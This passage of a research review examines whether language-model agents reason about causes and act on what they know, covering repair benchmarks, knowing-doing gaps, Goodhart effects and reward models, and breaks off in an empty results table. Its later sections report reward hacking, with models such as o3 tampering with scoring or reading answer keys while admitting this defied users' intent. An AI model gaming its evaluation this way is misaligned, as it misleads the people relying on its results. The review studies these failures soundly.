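Subgroups can hide an effect. If a treatment raises output by 10 in half the units and lowers it by 10 in the rest, the average change is zero, and an agent will detect the effect only if it splits its data by the right signal. The worlds with such subgroups always contain a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the exact subgroup policy in three of them but each time omitted the fix for the second cause. Agents failed on nearly all of these worlds, but since they had to handle both causes to succeed, the failures don't show how often they can find subgroups.

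### The surrogate structure

The surrogate worlds come closest to the problem of proxies. Suppose real yield and reported yield have both fallen from 1,000 to 700. One control raises reported yield by 300 and leaves real yield unchanged, while another raises both by 300. An agent that looks only at reported yield can't tell the two controls apart. It could distinguish them by another signal, such as leaf damage, if that signal falls only when the real problem is being solved. The agent would score 0 for recommending the first control and 1 for the second.

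The three leading models found a working fix in 72% to 78% of these worlds, among their best results for any structure. This is weak evidence that they recognised the misleading control. The score depends only on the true objective, so a recommendation that included both controls would still pass if the misleading one had no real effect. An agent could also succeed by chance if it tested the effective control first. The prompt described the grading, which may have warned agents not to trust the reported outcome. The fix rate also doesn't show how many failures came from choosing the misleading control.

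### A simple script does almost as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a procedure that involves no language model:

1. Measure the system once and rank the controls by how strongly their settings correlate with the outcome.
2. Test the top three in both directions.
3. Search for the best dose of the one or two that work best.

With the same 15 experiments, this script fixed 51% of the worlds. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, averaged 53%, or about one more world out of 54. A procedure that inferred a causal graph and then ran tests fixed 46% in its best version, which used the PC algorithm. Setting random controls to random doses fixed 13%.

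The script uses correlations only to choose what to test, and it needs no explanation of why a control works. So fixing about half of these worlds isn't strong evidence that an agent reasons causally. But the script can't explain the cause well, and on the full set of 540 worlds it fixed none that had competing causes or hidden subgroups.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the script kept all its data. On each turn, an agent saw only the report, the result of its last action and its own notes, and had to run code on the stored data to recover anything it hadn't written down. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full conversation instead, GPT-6 Astra's fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, well above the script's.

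### Memory and more experiments

The full conversation also raised GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate from 41% to 56%. Its other two ordinary runs scored 48% and 39%, so the gain is probably real. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of finding working fixes rose from 39% to 52%, but its acceptance rate barely rose. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not clearly benefit. So some agents had been losing evidence they had already collected.

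Extra experiments helped Claude Opus 5.5, whose acceptance rate rose from 17% with 15 experiments to 30% with 30. With only 8, its fix rate fell from 39% to 26%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A second part of ACED tells the agent which effect to estimate or which decision to make, and gives it four turns. The models rank quite differently on this part. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a system, answered 90% of the main questions correctly in its best set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%, and an algorithm that ran experiments aimed at the question reached 96%. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 41% to 77% depending on the set-up. An agent can therefore answer a given causal question well but be poor at working out which question to ask. The hardest decisions were those that had to improve one outcome without harming another.

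### Analysing data that someone else collected

Data scientists often can't run experiments. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests agents in this situation. Each problem comes with a story and a table of observational data, both generated from a hidden SCM. The agent has to read the causal relations from the story, write code to analyse the data, and decide whether the data can answer the question. If the effect isn't identifiable, the agent should decline to estimate it.

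In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion but isn't recorded, so it is a hidden confounder. One task is to identify which recorded variables an analyst must not adjust for. In some problems, the table also replaces an important variable with several noisy measurements of it and gives the true values for only a small share of the rows.

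On a 100-task exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks graded right or wrong, which include those a model should decline. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 81%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 73%. These pass rates are based on about 34 tasks per run. GLM 5.3 was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra on typical numerical estimates, but used more than 40 times as much text per task.

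These scores are much higher than the repair scores in ACED, which fits the rest of the evidence. In CausalDS the story describes the causal structure, so the agent has to apply it but not discover it. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder discovery is.

### What the synthetic worlds leave out

The designers of all these tests built the worlds themselves, so they can mark every answer exactly. In some respects, this probably makes the agents look more capable than they would be in a real factory. The ACED report lists every relevant control, every world has a working fix among those controls, and experiments are instant and harm nobody. Chen and colleagues add that the worlds have no measurement error and do not change over time.

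In another respect, ACED may underrate the agents. A real engineer would use knowledge of greenhouses to decide what to test first, but the random roles make that knowledge useless or misleading. This prevents an agent from succeeding by recall, as many earlier causal tests allowed, but it also prevents language models from using background knowledge, which they are good at. Chen and colleagues compare the agents with scripts, not with human engineers, so it is hard to say whether an acceptance rate of 43% is poor.

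The results indicate that when current agents know nothing useful in advance, the best can find a single cause about as reliably as a short script, and all of them nearly always fail when there are two. This doesn't establish how often an agent would find the cause of a real breakdown. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds in which domain knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer, which would test that more closely.

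## Do models act on the causal knowledge they can state?

An agent that has found or read about a cause still has to choose an action that uses that knowledge. A model has a knowing-doing gap when it states or represents something correctly but does not act on it. In the first section's example, Z affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. A model that states this and then sets X to try to raise Y has this gap.

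An agent might set X for any of three reasons, and each has a different remedy:

- The knowledge is missing. The agent believes that X affects Y and would say so if asked. It needs better information, and strictly speaking it has no gap.
- The knowledge is present, but the agent doesn't call on it. It would answer correctly if asked, but nothing in the task raised the question. A reminder should change its choice.
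- The knowledge is present but doesn't determine the choice. The agent writes down that X has no effect, or its internal activity encodes this, and it sets X anyway. Neither a reminder nor more causal facts would help.

An agent may also set X because it is pursuing a score that depends on X. In that case, it is using its knowledge well but for the wrong goal.

### A fair reference

To measure the gap between an agent's knowledge and its actions, a study must establish what the agent knew and how well it could have done by acting on that knowledge. Comparing the agent with a player who has more information overstates the gap. Suppose ships stop passing through a canal, and the agent can't yet tell whether the canal has closed or it is a false alarm. A player who knows the answer will pay for air freight only if the closure is real. An agent that guesses wrong will do worse than this player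 because it lacked that information.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests a language model that manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks, and compares it with a reference player that gets only the information the model gets. Six hidden conditions affect the importer's costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each week the model receives noisy signals of these conditions, places an order and writes its explanation of what is happening. A second language model records which problems the explanation mentions. The orders don't influence the hidden conditions, so every player faces the same events.

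The reference player uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hidden condition is. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the action with the lowest average cost. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all the signs. An agent's score is:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

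In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's skill score was 0.26, which is its saving over the simple rule ($562) divided by the reference player's saving ($2,169). A negative score means that ignoring the signs would have been cheaper.

The table gives the results for 50 episodes per model, run in July 2026. The last two columns show how often each model ran out of stock in weeks with a real problem.

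| Model | Skill | Problems named | Average delay in weeks | Ran out, problem named | Ran out, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | 11% |

All four models quickly named most of the problems, but their costs differed greatly. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at working out what is wrong.

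In the recorded episodes, models both underreacted and overreacted to disruptions. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks but ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit. Those units were stuck behind port congestion that the model had already diagnosed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by buying so much extra stock and freight protection that it scored −1.45.

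Deb and Krishnan's knowing-doing rate, which is how often a model runs out after a correct diagnosis, is a poor measure by itself. Models ran out more often in weeks when they had named the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to handle. A model can also keep this rate low by spending too much on protection.

Two other features of the test weaken the conclusion. The measures don't count false alarms, so a model that often reports nonexistent problems can still have a high detection rate, even though responding to false alarms costs money. The reference player knows the true probabilities, while the language models receive only a general description. In the simulation, port congestion lasts into the next week with probability 0.85, and a ship takes three weeks, so the chance that the congestion will have cleared when a new order arrives is at least 1 −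 0.85³, or 39%. A model without this information may name the problem correctly and still misjudge how much to order, so some of the shortfall may come from missing knowledge.

### Caution that depends on the question

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tests whether models state that evidence is too weak to support a causal conclusion. Its six scenarios describe companies that had adopted generative AI. In one, a consulting firm's average time to write a report fell by 40% after it adopted AI tools, but the firm had improved its working methods at the same time.

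Each scenario had two prompts. The academic prompt asked the model to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships and say whether the data showed an effect. The practical prompt asked for advice, such as how to present a proposal to management. Four models each answered every prompt ten times. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. In a second set of runs, Okumura followed the practical answers with one more sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

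| Share of cautious responses | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | Practical prompt, second set of runs | After the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The recovery is good evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge, because the extra sentence didn't mention confounders or any other specific problem. Okumura's explanation is that a request for practical help suppresses caution.

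But the two prompts differ in more than their purpose, because in five of the six scenarios the practical prompt leaves out the statistics. In one, the user says only that a supervisor has ordered the department to adopt AI fully, and asks how to draw up a plan. A model that answers such a prompt without mentioning confounders hasn't drawn a causal conclusion from weak data, since it received no data. Only 1 of the 200 responses to these five prompts was cautious.

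The practical prompt for the consulting firm does repeat the 40% figure, and 34 of the 40 responses to it were cautious. But it also asks "How should we judge this?" instead of asking for help with a plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the figure from the effect of the wording. Okumura attributes the difference to the wording and acknowledges that he classified the prompts only after seeing the results. The academic prompt also tells the model to think about causes.

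The experiment therefore shows that models often don't raise causal doubts unless the question invites them, but it probably overstates how often they ignore weak evidence in front of them. The scores also depend on what a response mentions, not what it recommends, so a model could improve its score by adding a paragraph on confounders while giving the same advice. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses. Okumura checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 90%.

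### What reasoning changes

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the grid-world study introduced in the first section, examined what happens between a model knowing something and choosing an action. The language model gpt-oss-20b had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid, and it saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers compared the move it made after reasoning with the move it gave when forced to answer immediately.

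They measured the gap as follows:

1. Train probes to read the agent's position, and whether it has the key and the door is open, from the model's internal activity.
2. Estimate how much the agent values each position from the moves it usually makes.
3. Calculate the average value of each possible move, given what the probes read.
4. Subtract the value of the agent's actual move from the value of the best one.

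If moving left is worth 2.0 on average and the agent moves up, which is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.27 with it. In positions the probes hadn't trained on, it fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

Yet the probes' top guess for the agent's position was right 13.1% of the time after reasoning, compared with 34.8% before. Reasoning apparently made the moves more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

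The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers estimated the values separately for the two conditions. The estimates for moves without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of new moves correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also inferred the values from the agent's own behaviour, so a consistent bad habit looks like a preference and doesn't add to the gap.

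The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. Changes of preference rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid. The accuracy of the model's answers about the current state changed in only 14 of 682 such cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all its answers stayed correct. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into the wall. These cases are the study's best evidence that the model can choose badly despite having correct knowledge.

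Editing the written reasoning had a large effect. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched that reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched in every case where its confidence in the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

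Editing the hidden state had much less effect. The researchers could predict how decided the model was from its internal activity at the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reasoning, and they edited the activity there. Pushing it towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at these tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

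The paper concludes only that these edits don't control the move. Editing the Othello network's internal representation of the board did change its predictions, so the method can work when researchers find the part of the activity that the model uses. The text edits tested something different because they specified which move to make. They show that the model follows its written reasoning, but not that correcting a false belief about the grid would correct the move.

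### Beliefs about opponents

In a game against an opponent with fixed habits, a player who knows those habits can calculate the average payoff of each option. Suppose option A has a payoff of 4 if the opponent plays A and 9 if they play B, while option B has payoffs of 7 and 5 in the same two cases. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, option A averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5 and option B averages 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4, so the player should choose B.

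Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games like this one. They used probes to read each model's estimate of the opponent's habits from its internal activity, then worked out the best reply to that estimate. This reply scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play, which covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play.

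The models therefore had the information they needed, but the comparison doesn't show that failing to use beliefs caused all of the loss. If payoffs are independent random numbers, in half of all games one option pays more whatever the opponent does. In those games, the opponent's habits are irrelevant, and a player who chooses badly has failed to compare the payoffs. The prompt also told the models to reply with only the letter of the option they chose, so they couldn't write out the calculation. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models favoured particular letters, which explains part of the loss.

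Pushing the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent moved their play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of the repeated games, compared with 50% by chance. Writing a model's own decoded belief into its prompt changed its play more, but didn't reliably increase its payoffs. Stating the belief should have increased payoffs if the models had only failed to retrieve it, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning a belief into the best choice.

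### Tools and treatments

An agent with a calculator or a search engine has to decide when to use it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined this decision in four small open models. It counted a tool as necessary for a model unless that model answered the question correctly without it in all ten attempts. By this standard, the models made the wrong decision on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

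Probes could often read from the model's activity both whether it needed the tool and whether it would call it, though they were less reliable on the factual questions. In most of the errors, the activity indicated a need but the model didn't call the tool, or the reverse. On 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B used the calculator without needing it, which does little harm. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when it needed to on 39.0% of the problems, which is more serious.

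Larger models show gaps between stated knowledge and action in both directions. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, and separately let them do the task. Of the tasks, 398 needed no tool, such as translation. GPT-5 answered that it needed no tool in 94% of these tasks but avoided tools in only 59%. GPT-4o answered correctly in 24% and avoided tools in 46%, so its behaviour was better than its answers. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

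In medicine, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank the cases as well as the probe does and still miss most hazards because it sets the threshold for a warning too high. The model did miss most of the hazards, but the size of the gap isn't meaningful.

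Not acting can also be right. If a wrong treatment is ten times as bad as referring a patient to a specialist, and a right treatment does no harm, committing to a treatment is better only if the model is more than 90% sure. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models identified the deciding fact but didn't commit to a treatment in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases. The most cautious models did this most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did it least often, partly because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

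### Agents that find a fix recommend it

The repair experiments by Chen and colleagues are evidence against a large gap, since agents that ran a working fix nearly always recommended it.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its agents have a limited budget for observations and interventions, which they use to find the direct causes of an outcome. The benchmark traces each wrong answer to one of four steps: designing an experiment that isolates the effect, covering every candidate cause, collecting enough data, and resolving conflicting evidence. In 3,802 episodes with 13 models, almost every failure occurred in the first three steps. The agents drew sound conclusions from the evidence they had but often failed to collect useful evidence.

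These results count against the idea that agents generally ignore what they have found, but the tests make it easy to act on a finding. An agent that has just seen a setting restore the output only has to submit the same setting. The importer's agent has to turn a diagnosis into a quantity, a route and a date without having seen a successful order. It makes sense for a gap between diagnosis and action to appear there and not in the repair task.

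Some failures to collect evidence could also be knowing-doing gaps. A model may be able to explain that a fair comparison changes one factor at a time, and then change two in its own experiment. Asking the same models to criticise their own experimental designs would show how often this happens. Agents may also fail to act on a result because they no longer have it. Access to the full conversation helped some of the repair agents, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes language models as functions without memory that rely on a surrounding program to keep track of the state of a task.

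A good action doesn't prove good knowledge either, since nearly half of the working fixes in the repair experiments came with a wrong explanation.

### Which of these studies test causal knowledge?

Among these studies, only Okumura's, the repair experiments and *Causal Discovery Bench* directly test knowledge of causes. Okumura's measures whether models express a causal doubt, and *Causal Discovery Bench* measures whether they name the right causes. Of the three, only the repair experiments score an action by its effects.

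The importer's task is causal in a narrower sense. The model must infer which hidden problem explains the signs, but Deb and Krishnan point out that the prompt supplies the causal structure and that the model has nothing to discover by intervening. The grid world tests knowledge of the current state, the games test knowledge of an opponent's habits, the tool studies test a model's knowledge of its own abilities, and the clinical studies test medical judgement.

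The rates in these other studies shouldn't be applied to causal knowledge, because they depend heavily on the task, the model and whether the model could reason before answering. The studies' explanations are more likely to apply. If a model has trouble turning a correct belief about an opponent into the best choice, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better with a correct belief about a cause. Causal knowledge may even be harder to act on when it counts against an option that looks good in the records.

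A direct test could use the repair worlds in which one control changes only the reported yield. After an agent has finished its experiments, the researchers would ask one copy whether that control improves the real yield, and ask another copy for a fix. If the first copy answers wrongly, the knowledge is probably missing. If it answers correctly but the second recommends the control anyway, the agent isn't acting on knowledge it can state. The researchers could then ask two more copies for a fix, after reminding one to consider whether each control affects the real yield and telling the other the correct answer. If the reminder is enough to stop the agent from recommending the control, the agent hadn't used what it knew. If even the correct answer doesn't change the recommendation, the knowledge isn't determining the choice.

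## What does the evidence imply for proxies in more capable systems?

An agent that sets the wrong variable may be failing to use what it knows, or it may be raising a score that depends on that variable. Whether better causal learning would help depends on which of these is happening.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy. In causal Goodhart, an intervention causes the collapse. For example, pupils who have learned more usually get higher marks. If a teacher raises the marks by editing the register, the pupils learn nothing more, and the marks no longer show how much they have learned.

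Other interventions have similar effects. Giving pupils the answers on the morning of the exam changes a variable that lies between learning and marks. Training them in exam technique changes a common cause of several scores. Suppose each of two test scores is the sum of technique, with variance 1, and independent noise, with variance 0.25. The scores then have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8. If training brings everyone to the same high level of technique, average scores on both tests rise but the correlation falls to zero, so a pupil's score on one test no longer predicts their score on the other.

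### Mistaken levers and gamed scores

Causal Goodhart can happen because a system acts on a correlate that it wrongly takes to be a cause of the goal. It can also happen without a mistaken belief, when the system has learned what moves the score and acts on that instead of the goal.

Suppose a help desk wants to solve callers' problems and uses their ratings as a proxy. In past records, long calls get high ratings, but only because patient staff spend longer on calls and also solve more problems.

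| Action | Effect on ratings | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Make calls longer | 0 | 0 |
| Teach staff to fix more faults | +1 | +1 |
| Give callers a voucher | +3 | 0 |

An agent that trusts the records might make calls longer, which achieves nothing. Knowing the true effects would correct this mistaken lever. An agent that aims for high ratings and knows only the first two effects will teach the staff, which also solves more problems. Once it discovers the effect of vouchers, it will switch to them. Ratings then improve by 3 instead of 1, but the gain in problems solved falls from 1 to 0. In this case of a gamed score, the agent's better causal knowledge made the outcome worse.

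Manheim and Garrabrant call a similar pattern the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India. In the story, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people who understood what caused the payments bred cobras to collect the money.

### The argument that causal learning helps

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. The system is trying to achieve the goal, not to raise the score.
2. It pushes a useless correlate only because its causal model is wrong.
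3. More capable systems will have more accurate causal models.
4. They will choose actions that fit those models.

The leading models succeeded in the repair worlds with a misleading control, which is some evidence that current agents can pursue a stated goal. But their prompt described the grading, whereas training often rewards whatever is easy to measure.

The converse theorem of Richens and Everitt supports the second premise, since an accurate causal model is enough to choose well. But the model must also include the effects of the system's own actions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many windmills in one place slows the wind, so the relationship stops holding even though it was correct when measured.

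The evidence that capable systems have better causal models is mixed. The best agents repaired far more systems than weaker agents did, but found working fixes only about as often as a short script did. The theorems are also limited, because they cover only variables that affect the agent's own reward. An agent that keeps ratings high under every kind of change must have learned what affects ratings, but it may have learned nothing about repairs that fail after the caller has given a rating.

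Agents nearly always recommended a fix they had seen work, but some did badly when they had to use a correct diagnosis to work out a quantity or a plan.

The argument is sound where its premises hold, and an agent may not need a causal model to avoid acting on a proxy that doesn't affect its goal. Like the bandit learner in the first section, the help desk's agent could learn by trial that longer calls solve no more problems. The paper *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) asks whether standard reinforcement-learning methods can reliably learn this, since an agent must separate the effects of its own actions from changes with other causes.

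### The argument that causal learning doesn't help

The pessimistic argument also has four premises:

1. Training rewards a score that can rise without the goal.
2. Better causal knowledge helps a system find ways to raise the score that don't serve the goal.
3. A system trained on the score will use them, even if it can tell that its users would object.
4. People won't notice and correct this in time.

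The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from reward models, and the evidence for the others from tests of language-model agents.

### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A reward model is a network trained to score behaviour, so that another system can learn by raising the score. It usually learns from comparisons. If the model gives behaviours A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers B is:

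P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two behaviours score 0 and 2, the predicted probability that the second is preferred is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences, so any feature that correlates with preferred behaviour can raise the score.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person, or scratch an itch. The researchers used each task's known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

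| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that a learned reward predicts preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when a system optimises it. In every task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward. The bad behaviour therefore came from the robot exploiting a flawed proxy, not from a failure to learn.

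The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let d be the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is roughly −|d|. In most training examples the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal, and the model learned something like −d. With the spoon 30 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward would be −30 and the learned reward +30, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

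Here the reward model was using a real cause of the reward in the wrong way, so removing irrelevant inputs didn't help. In the reaching task, by contrast, the model had learned to reward fast joint movement, which correlated slightly with success in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs in that task greatly improved the robot's performance.

A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to the behaviour it produced. When the simulated preferences contained noise, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Larger networks did not reliably help. Hiding a cause from the reward model was also harmful. When its input left out the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food, and it succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with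 97.3% when the input included the food. A robot whose own input left out the food but which learned from the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors reward confusion. They differ from the CoinRun failure, where the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal. Better causal learning by the reward model could fix these errors, but better causal learning by the agent would only help it exploit them.

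### Training reward models on causes

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows why ordinary training rewards long answers. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality and the length of an answer, but people's preferences depend only on quality. The reward model's inputs are the length and a noisy measurement of quality.

Suppose engagement has variance 1, and quality and length each equal engagement plus separate noise of variance 1. Measured quality adds further noise of variance 1, and preference is twice the true quality. The best linear prediction is then:

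predicted preference = 1.2 × measured quality + 0.4 × length

Length gets a positive weight because it contains information about quality that the noisy measurement misses. Including it improves prediction, since the formula explains 70% of the variation in preference, compared with 67% for measured quality alone. But an agent that adds five units of length gains 2 points of reward without improving the answer. The simulation's causal reward model first removes from the other variables whatever length can predict, and then gives length a weight of about zero. This works because the simulation's designers knew that length had no effect.

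Developers of real reward models don't have a list of every misleading feature. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to manage without one, using a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model trains on these pairs and learns to prefer the better version.
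3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant any longer, so the reward model learns to ignore the remaining differences, such as length.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judges wrongly or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% (the paper's introduction gives 4.5%). The largest gains were 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome also did better than its rivals at choosing the best of N answers, for various N. Choosing among existing answers is a milder test than training a model to raise the score, because training can produce answers unlike any the reward model has seen.

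The method also relies on a language model to identify the causal attributes. If the language model's list leaves out an attribute that matters, or its rewrites change several attributes at once, the reward model will learn those errors.

Other methods try to make the reward ignore particular features. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), some causal remedies weaken the influence of misleading features and others strengthen the influence of real causes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward to be statistically independent of a feature such as length, because it is hard to write the same answer at half the length. The paper acknowledges that independence is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a reward that added a point for length on half of all questions and subtracted one on the other half could be uncorrelated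 with length overall but still easy to exploit.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and trains the non-causal part to carry no information about the reward. The theorems on hidden causes do not guarantee in general that such a split separates out the true causes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a reward model for five style-related biases, including length, while the model is in use, so it covers only biases that someone has identified.

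Another approach is to collect better information from people. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks people for the reason behind each preference and reports much less causal confusion than with preferences alone. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents that learned from explanations which of several confounded features mattered.

A remedy can also depend on a new proxy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) aims to make a language model behave the same way when only the demographic details in a prompt change. Behaviour is hard to compare directly, so the method compares rewards. But equal rewards don't imply equal behaviour, since a reward model may give the same score to two quite different pieces of advice.

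A useful test should break the correlation between style and quality. RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, takes pairs of better and worse answers and rewrites each in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In the hard cases, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and in the easy cases the better answer does. A reward model that scored answers only by how elaborate their style was would get every easy case right and every hard case wrong. Such tests can show that a reward model resists known biases, but an optimising agent may find a bias that nobody has tested.

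### Agents that raise the score and disavow it

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, tested several models on programming and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In some runs, the model got a high score without doing the task, by interfering with the scoring or obtaining the answer used for marking. The report concentrates on OpenAI's model o3.

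After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding four different instructions to the prompt of one task, such as telling the model not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to exploit the scoring. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still exploited the scoring in 14 of 20 runs.

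This is good evidence for the pessimistic argument's third premise. The model could identify the problem when asked, and a reminder did not change its choice. A lack of causal knowledge can't explain the behaviour either, because interfering with a score requires knowing how the score is produced.

But the evidence has limits. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions fit the user's intention. METR adds that models may treat the tests as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome, and that they could probably tell the high-stakes prompt was contrived. The behaviour also appeared in only 0.7% of runs in one large set of tasks, although METR may have missed some cases.

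METR points out that a model receives no reward for its scores in these tests, so the behaviour is evidence of what it learned in training. The behaviour could be a habit that was rewarded there rather than a search for the highest score. A habit would appear mainly in situations like those in training, while a system that pursued the score would use new causal knowledge to find new exploits.

METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who exploited the scoring as the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing how to game a score and having an incentive to do so aren't always enough, and that the person or system must also be willing.

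Some evidence suggests that causal information makes exploits easier to find. The model exploited the scoring more than 43 times as often in a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as in a set where it could not. But the first set may also have been harder and used different supporting software, and seeing the scoring code may have suggested the idea of exploiting it.

In the same report, the agent showed both failures on one programming task. It often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming that they were available. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the attempts could not have raised the score. Better causal knowledge would have corrected the mistake, but the agent might then have looked for an exploit that worked.

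### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

The problem also affects tests of how capable a system is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. The estimate depends on how METR counts the runs in which it detected cheating.

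| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
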